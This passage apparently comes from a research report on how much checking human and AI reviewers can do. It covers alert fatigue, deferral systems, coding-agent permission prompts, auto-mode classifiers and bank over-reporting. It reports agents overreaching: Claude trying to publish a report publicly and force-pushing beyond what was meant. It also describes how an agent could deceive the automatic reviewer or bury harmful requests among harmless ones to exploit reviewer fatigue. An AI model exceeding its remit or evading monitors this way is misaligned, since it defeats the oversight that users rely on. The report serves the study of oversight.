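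Earlier studies summarised by Ancker and colleagues disagree about the effect of alert volume. One influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share dismissed. But after one hospital withdrew irrelevant alerts, the share that pharmacists dismissed fell from 93% to 86%. The study with the best design was a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. The trial measured memory rather than action, but sicker patients among the people who got more messages would not easily explain its result.

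Newer hospital research mostly agrees that volume is a problem, though its measurements are less reliable. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and dismissed more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Because the study relied on nurses' own reports at a single point in time, it cannot establish cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counted 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

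The review of medication alerts also lists possible remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity, asking for a reason when someone dismisses a serious one, and training a model to suppress alerts that a prescriber usually dismisses. The last remedy could backfire if people dismiss alerts because they are overloaded, since the model would then learn to suppress alerts that deserved a closer look.

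These studies often use "alert fatigue" to mean several different problems. A reviewer may check badly because they are tired, have too little time for each case, or have come to expect that nothing is wrong. Each cause needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Too little time for each case

Ancker and colleagues found a link between acceptance and the number of reminders in a single visit, but none with how many patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This pattern looks more like crowding than tiredness, although yearly totals are a crude measure of tiredness. Visit time is limited, so each extra reminder leaves less time for the others. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* named time pressure and bad timing among the causes of alert fatigue. One said they quickly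 dismissed an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's record because they had opened it for another purpose.

Errors attributed to fatigue can also reflect a lack of time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load was 50. Over an eight-hour day, 50 cases allow nearly ten minutes each, but 162 allow about three. The radiologist may have been exhausted, but even a rested one would have had to hurry.

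When reviewers have too little time for each case, the remedy is to send them fewer cases or add reviewers. An AI can send fewer by raising its cut-off for referral as the backlog grows. Compulsory breaks leave even less time per case if the caseload stays the same. Where alerts compete with other work, better timing also helps, because a reviewer who is already thinking about the subject needs less time to answer well.

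### Expecting that nothing is wrong

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, even if they are rested and can take as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

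Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage images and cancers in mammograms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* extended it to searches for several targets at once, where the more common a target was, the better people did on it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people miss 40% or more of rare targets in some experiments. Targets are even rarer in real searches, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put their prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage well below 1%.

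One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that those who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Another is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer ones. Even those targets were far more common than cancers are in a screening session.

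Wolfe's group later tested several remedies in the laboratory, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of searches with frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread such searches through the task instead of bunching them. Their probes are a form of seeded test, a case with a known right answer placed among real ones to measure whether reviewers are checking. The searchers learned the answer after each probe, and they missed fewer real targets as a result. But in a search for two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the probes contained that kind. Eye tracking showed that this was because the probes drew people's eyes towards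 things that resembled the probed target and did not make them inspect more of the display. A team that plants examples of one kind of AI error can therefore expect its reviewers to get better at spotting that kind, but should not count on much improvement with other kinds.

An AI's choice of what to refer can also change how often reviewers find something. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. If it refers them all, 1% of the cases are harmful, and at the 2005 experiment's miss rate a reviewer catches seven. Suppose instead it refers only the 20 it judges riskiest, and eight of those are harmful, or 40%. If the reviewer misses about 7%, as in the experiment's common-target condition, they again catch about seven, with one-fiftieth of the reviews. The example applies laboratory rates to a different task, so the exact numbers mean little. But it shows how referring everything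 "to be safe" can take up much more of a reviewer's attention without catching anything extra. Coding agents that repeatedly ask permission for harmless commands put their users in the same position as the reviewer of all 1,000 actions.

Lång and colleagues deliberately made a similar change in MASAI. They expected radiologists who knew the risk score to be more suspicious of high-risk images and to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. In the high-risk group, one mammogram in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis. Among scores of 1 to 7, about one in 5,000 did, so a radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour would find one cancer in about 100 hours. Probably nobody can stay alert for that long. Having a radiologist read those images still gives some protection against the AI's mistakes, but probably much less than it does for mammograms with a score of 10.

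### How much do experts tire?

Tiredness is the oldest explanation for missed signals. Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer submarines and aircraft 30 to 45 minutes into a shift, and later experiments found similar declines in people who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Some employers now limit continuous work for this reason. Airport baggage screeners, for example, take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

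*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the decline occurs in real screening. It used records from 1.07 million women in England, whose mammograms were read by 360 experts. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. The proportion of cancers they detected did not fall over as many as 200 mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% at the 200th. Most of the reduction in recalls was in false alarms, so their overall accuracy improved.

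In half of the original trial, the two experts who read each batch worked through it in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the decline wasn't caused by easier cases coming later. Most likely, the experts came to need more evidence before recalling someone. In England, this shift caused no detectable drop in the number of cancers found. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 mammograms while false alarms fell by 19%. Whether the shift does harm therefore depends on how readily reviewers recall women to begin with.

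Breaks do not clearly help accuracy either. *Take a break* found that a break during a two-hour session of reading three-dimensional breast images left radiologists less tired but did not significantly change their accuracy. However, the radiologists were experienced, and the session may have been too short to show a difference. For experts who control their own pace, tiredness within a session seems to matter less than most people assume. These results provide little evidence about people who have to answer whenever an AI asks.

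### FALCON and the cost of one more referral

FALCON, the system that *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* introduced in April 2026, weighs each referral's effect on the reviewer's later cases.

It starts with a curve of the reviewer's accuracy. Let n be the number of cases the reviewer has handled in the session. Accuracy begins at w₀ and rises to a peak, w_peak, at n = n₁ as the reviewer warms up:

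accuracy = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n / n₁)²

After that it falls in an S-shaped curve towards a floor, w_base. The midpoint of the fall is at n₂, and k sets how steep it is:

accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(n − n₂)))

In a session of 100 cases, using one of the paper's sets of values, the reviewer starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% after five cases. Accuracy then drops to 96% by the 20th case, 85% by the 38th and 73% by the 58th.

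FALCON bases each decision on the current image and n, which goes up by one if it refers the image and stays the same if the AI decides. This makes the choice a sequential problem, because a referral that is best for the current image may not be worth its effect on later ones.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to send a 38th case, and 20 more will follow either way. The reviewer would be 85% accurate on the extra case, but sending it would push each of the later 20 one place further down the curve, lowering the expected number of correct decisions on them by 0.11. The net benefit is that of a review at 73% accuracy, the reviewer's level at the 58th case. If all errors are equally serious, the AI should therefore keep the case when it is more than 73% likely to be right. If it considered only the reviewer's present state, it would refer every case on which it was less than 85% sure.

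FALCON learns its policy by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct decision. Upper and lower limits control how many cases go to the reviewer. For an automation rate of about 40%, for instance, the limits are 55% and 65% of cases. A penalty enforces the upper limit and adjusts itself during training:

new penalty = max(0, old penalty + step size × (referrals − upper limit))

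If the policy refers too much, the penalty grows until referring less scores better. A second penalty grows when the policy refers too little. The lower limit on referrals allows methods to be compared at the same automation rate, but in real use it could force referrals that bring no benefit. Both penalties stop adjusting when training ends, unlike the price in Reid and colleagues' system.

The researchers compared FALCON with four earlier deferral methods on four sets of images. The scores below are percentage accuracy, averaged over all automation rates.

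| Dataset | Task | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Sort pictures into 100 classes | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang | Classify colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K | Name the emotion in a photograph | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone | Classify collagen fibres under a microscope | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON performed best at every automation rate on all four datasets, and its advantage was especially clear at high rates, where few cases are referred to people. One earlier method also did well at high rates but fell behind when people handled more of the work.

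On CIFAR-100, the researchers also varied how quickly the reviewer tired. They tested each pattern twice, once with a system trained on that pattern and once with a system trained on a broader mix.

| Reviewer | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best earlier method | FALCON, trained on a mix | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
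| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 67.5 |

The fastest-tiring reviewer's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. Dividing the work between the AI and the reviewer at intermediate automation rates beat either working alone when the reviewer tired rapidly or normally, but not when the reviewer stayed accurate. When every method had trained on the reviewer's pattern of accuracy, FALCON led by 0.8 points with the steady reviewer and 5.0 with the fastest-tiring one. The value of planning for tiredness therefore depends heavily on how much people tire.

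These experiments simulate all human performance. At any given point in a session, the reviewer is equally accurate on every image, so the tests don't measure the effect of sending people the cases they are best at. Every image is also equally tiring. In another test, the researchers simulated decisions using a curve based on real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a 1997 study, and FALCON again did best. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such fall in a far larger set of real readings. The steady reviewer is the closest match to self-paced experts like theirs, and FALCON's advantage over methods trained on the same pattern was smallest for that reviewer.

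The simulation also assumes that reviewers recover fully between sessions and not at all during one. Someone who has waited an hour while the AI handled easy cases is therefore as tired as someone who has done the same number of reviews without a pause. FALCON can limit a reviewer's fatigue by sending fewer cases, but it cannot learn to give the reviewer a rest before a hard one.

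## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent uses a permission prompt to ask the user to judge an action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, when in Manual mode, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user approves or refuses the proposed command, and can also tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that type. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit certain files freely. It asks permission when it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as fetch a file from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

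Each permission request is an escalation, and a developer may receive hundreds in a day. Users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. Claude can also present a plan before starting work. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions.

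### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A reviewer may approve 97% of requests out of carelessness or because that many are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz and others at OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's automatic reviewer assesses every request Codex makes to leave its sandbox and approves about 99%. Claude Code's users therefore refuse a larger share of requests than a machine that examines each one. The comparison is rough because the two products require approval for different things, but a low refusal rate is clearly compatible with real checking.

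How users avoid the prompts is better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python. In practice, that allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. OpenAI found similar Python rules among its own staff.

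Some prompts also give the user too little information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt typically shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

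Many developers say they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and see more prompts, though the gap remained after the researchers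 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured people's attention directly in the study it published in August. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands actually ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews actions.

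The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped a command whenever the tester or the classifier objected would have caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises detection by about half a percentage point and requires that person to answer every prompt in the session.

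The table also shows that testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. A second reviewer helps most when their errors differ from the first reviewer's, but here many of the same commands seem to have got past both.

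Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness, hurry or the expectation that nothing is wrong could explain the decline. So could a difference between testers, if those who got through more than 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The low early rate is more worrying than the decline, because even if every tester had stayed as alert as at the start, they would have let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Sending them fewer prompts of the same kind would not have made their approval a reliable check.

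### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk and less reason than an owner to know which files mattered. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for developers working on their own code.

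The headline comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at the company, so it was not succeeding by blocking everything.

In the same tests, however, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of the 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so the 11% rate in August does not establish that the classifier had improved. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people had caught cases that the classifier may have missed.

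In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). Claude took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Whether that was acceptable depended on what the user meant, which the user knows best. The August study used commands that were dangerous whatever the user had meant, so it tested people where knowing their own intentions helps least. Anthropic conceded in March that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

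Data from real use offers some support for the August result, though weaker support than a controlled study would. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve actions manually may do riskier work. Rates among flagged sessions are also weak evidence about sessions in general, because the systems may flag the two modes for different reasons.

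People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

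Several differences could account for the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do, and they made 18 decisions in about 11 minutes. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The visual search experiments found that people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Yan's result suggests that people can check an agent's actions under good conditions, though even these participants allowed four in ten of the actions nobody had asked for. The acceptable answer was also less clear than with a dangerous command. For example, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

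### What replaces the prompt

Auto mode rations the user's attention by deciding most actions without asking the user. Anthropic describes three levels. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead automatically, as do commands that match a narrow rule written by the user. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review and undo them later through version history. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes commands that match a rule broad enough to allow almost anything, because auto mode ignores such rules.

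The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about that action before deciding. In both stages, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
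|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage thus reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones, all of which reach the classifier. The fast filter alone would stop about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action. Both stages together would stop about 40 harmless actions and miss nearly two dangerous ones. A person who reviewed everything the second stage cleared would read about 810 harmless requests to find one dangerous one. Someone who performed like the August testers would probably approve that one too. The extra review is worthwhile only if the reviewer reads far more carefully than they did.

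When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code does not normally refer it to the user. Claude receives the reason for the block, then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no one is present.

This limit keeps occasional false alarms from interrupting the user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to reach 20 blocks. But the limit counts how often the classifier blocks Claude, regardless of the stakes. Three blocked attempts to install a minor tool bring in a person, while a disastrous command that the classifier wrongly allows does not. A rule based on the gain from deferral would also refer an action to a person when the classifier rated it probably safe, if a mistake would be serious enough and a person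 could judge the action better.

Codex rations approval in much the same way. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues reported that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way forward after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. That is 240 times fewer interruptions than manual approval would have caused, in line with the company's general estimate of about 200. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the overreaching actions in an artificial test set, close to the August figure for Claude Code, though the two companies used different tests.

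OpenAI's documentation calls automatic review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It replaces the person who answers permission requests, but does not cover actions that never produce a request. OpenAI warns that testers misled the automatic reviewer into approving commands, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary or do harm inside the sandbox, where its actions are not reviewed.

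A user who receives three requests instead of 720 can spend far longer on each, but may not do so. In one condition of Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and left ten for the participant, including all seven that overreached. This raised the share of prompts that deserved refusal from 39% to 70%, but it did not make participants stricter. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the group that saw all 18. The result may not apply to a developer who goes from hundreds of prompts to a handful, because the filter removed only eight prompts and overreach was already common among the unfiltered actions.

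Yan also let people set rules in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still went to prompts. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed each action separately. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than that group. Part of the difference in approvals may arise because people who had chosen "never" for an action were not asked about it again. Still, a person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so the rules failed mainly because people had deferred the decisions to the prompts.

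Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. It makes sense only if, unlike with routine prompts, the user knows beforehand that the action matters, understands the system and sets aside time to review it. Auto mode already requires something similar for one category of action. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, either of which takes more thought than clicking "approve".

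### When asking more lets more through

If reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system referred every action above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer.

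Let n be the number of reviews so far and C the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of detection by two percentage points, until it reaches a minimum of 20% after 40 more reviews. With a capacity of 25, that happens at the 65th review.

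If the threshold for asking a reviewer is high, the system allows many dangerous actions without asking, but if it is low, the system asks so often that the reviewer approves dangerous actions without scrutiny. Turan looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through in total.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the system escalates everything |
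|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a review capacity of 25, escalating about 80 of the 125 actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones, and escalating all 125 let through 57%. Both rates are high because the set of actions was difficult and the scoring model often failed to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. Since review became less effective as escalations increased, an attacker could exploit this by burying a harmful request among many harmless ones.

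The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan states. Nobody fitted the formula to real reviewers. Like the simulations used to test FALCON, the result shows what would happen if people tired in a particular way.

The harm from over-asking also depends on the order of the requests. Suppose the reviewer could handle the riskiest 80 actions first and the other 45 afterwards. The later reviews could not affect the earlier ones, and even a reviewer at the floor would catch a fifth of any dangerous actions among the 45, which would all go ahead without review. Escalating everything would then be better than stopping at 80. In this model, over-asking does harm only when harmless requests come before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. A team that reviews a day's batch can avoid much of that harm by sorting the requests by risk. A coding agent usually can't, because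 it needs an answer before it takes the next step and cannot predict its later requests.

Anthropic's testers started out catching about 17% of the dangerous actions they saw, not 100%, and fell to about 5%. If real reviewers behave like that, changing how often the agent asks can alter their catch rate by at most 12 percentage points. Turan's simulation is more relevant to reviewers who start out competent but tire as requests accumulate.

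### Approving a plan or an action

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. One reason may be that a plan is easier to judge, because it describes the work in ordinary language before the agent has done any of it, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. The 39% rate is good evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them, which the 3% rate doesn't show for actions. But the 39% rate doesn't measure how well people catch danger, because a user may reject a safe plan that would take too long or change the wrong feature.

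Reviewing plans also helps with the problems that developers most often have with agents. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 54% because it chose a poor or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding often shows in the plan, where one correction settles dozens of later actions. Reviewing a plan is therefore a much better use of limited attention than reviewing any one of the commands that carry it out.

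Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Dangerous actions often arise when something goes wrong partway through a task. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No reasonable plan would have listed that step. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do.

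It therefore seems sensible to have people approve the plan and a machine check each action against it. The agent would return to the user when it needed to do something the plan did not cover. Among developers who had intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. A specific plan might also help with the classifier's most common failure. If the user had approved a plan that named the force-push, the classifier would not have to guess whether "clean up the PR" included one. However, the classifier would need to see the approved plan, and Anthropic withholds Claude's writing from it for good reason. The system would have to pass on the exact version the user approved, without any later argument from Claude about what the plan allows.

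Experienced Claude Code users seem to be choosing to move away from approving every step. An earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Interrupting lets users choose what to review, but it works only if they are watching and the harm happens slowly enough for them to stop it.

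### How to detect rubber-stamping

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks provided did not catch. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

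Review time distinguished the cases much better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The gap overstates the difference in checking time, because repairing a defect also takes time. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% against 43%), presumably reading or thinking. Measuring activity by clicks and keystrokes could therefore make the more careful reviewer look less active.

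Review time at a permission prompt works best as a minimum threshold. If someone approves a 40-line script one second after it appears, they have not read it. A longer delay doesn't prove that they did, since they may have been doing something else. A gradual fall in review time also doesn't prove that checking has stopped. The English mammogram readers sped up over a long session and found just as many cancers.

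Refusal rates need a standard of comparison. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer refuses 1%. An organisation can have experts re-examine a random sample of approved requests to estimate what the rate should have been. It can also check whether reviewers refuse risky requests more often. A reviewer who refuses 3% of file edits and 3% of commands that delete databases is probably not telling them apart. Comparing reviewers who receive similar requests also helps, although one who refuses much less often than the others may be better at recognising harmless commands.

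Seeded tests come closest to measuring whether reviewers catch dangerous requests, because the right answer is known. Anthropic's August study was a large seeded test, and its method would suit routine use. It changed the text of the prompt, recorded the answer and made sure that nothing dangerous could run whatever the reviewer clicked. But it tested each person only once, so it could measure only the group. Judging an individual takes several tests. A reviewer who catches half of all dangerous requests would miss five planted ones in a row about 3% of the time, so five straight misses are strong evidence that this person catches fewer than half. The tests should also include harmless requests that look alarming, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual.

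Planted requests can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had just seen the agent's code fail visibly caught the hidden defect in the next task 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught it once in 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that a visible failure sharpens attention only briefly, so planting requests close together would make reviewers look more attentive than they usually are. Participants also learned their results halfway through the experiment, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of that rise, but telling reviewers promptly which planted requests they missed takes almost no effort and gives them a reason to examine the next one.

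## Over-reporting to financial authorities and a surge of immigration appeals

In the coding-agent examples, asking too often wore reviewers down or led them to expect that nothing was wrong. Over-reporting can be a problem even for a reader who never tires, because if someone reports everything, a report no longer shows that a case deserves attention. Governments have long had this problem with banks' reports of possible money laundering.

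US banks must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. They must also report cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN, as its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains. Criminals can get round the $10,000 rule by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, so the government introduced suspicious-activity reports in 1996. It left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn exactly what to avoid, but this also leaves banks unsure what they have to report.

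### A bank that pays only for silence

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the system as a game between a bank and a government over a single transfer, which is either legal or money laundering. The bank decides whether to pay for a check, which gives a high or low signal of suspicion and is sometimes wrong. It then decides whether to report the transfer. The government sees only whether the bank has reported, and chooses how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

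The bank cannot tell the government how suspicious a transfer looked, and it pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer. (One bank reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.) Let q be the probability that a transfer is laundering, given the bank's signal. Let d be the probability that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer, F the fine and r the cost of filing a report. The bank reports when

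q × d × F > r

If F is large enough, this holds even for transfers that look innocent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of transfers are laundering, the bank's check gives the right signal 90% of the time, a check costs $10, and a report costs $50. A transfer with a high signal has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.11% chance. If reports are informative and the government finds it worthwhile to uncover the truth about half of the reported transfers, then under the model's assumptions about costs it will uncover the truth about only 0.67% of unreported ones, because they are much less likely to be laundering.

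Not reporting a low-signal transfer therefore leads to a fine about once in 133,000 times. If the fine is $6.6 million, not reporting costs the bank an average of $50 per transfer, the same as filing a report. The table shows the results for different fines.

| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $28,500 | Checks nothing and reports nothing | 6% |
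| About $254,000 to $6.6 million | Checks every transfer and reports the suspicious ones | 45% |
| Above $6.6 million | Checks every transfer and reports them all | 6% |

For fines between $28,500 and $254,000, the model has no stable outcome in which both sides stick to one choice. Above $6.6 million, society is worse off than with no fines at all, because the bank wastes money on checks and reports while the government learns no more than it would if the bank reported nothing.

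Some of the drop from 45% to 6% occurs because the government investigates less when reports carry no information, since investigation is then less worthwhile. If it spent as much as before but spread the effort evenly over all transfers, it would prosecute about 16% of laundering. The remaining 29 percentage points of the drop occur because the government doesn't know which transfers to investigate.

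### Lower fines and a fee for each report

Takáts's most obvious remedy is to lower the fines. He also suggests a "safe harbor", a period in which regulators promise not to fine banks that report well. Both remedies go against the usual idea that heavier penalties deter more crime, but the bank in this model is an informant rather than a criminal.

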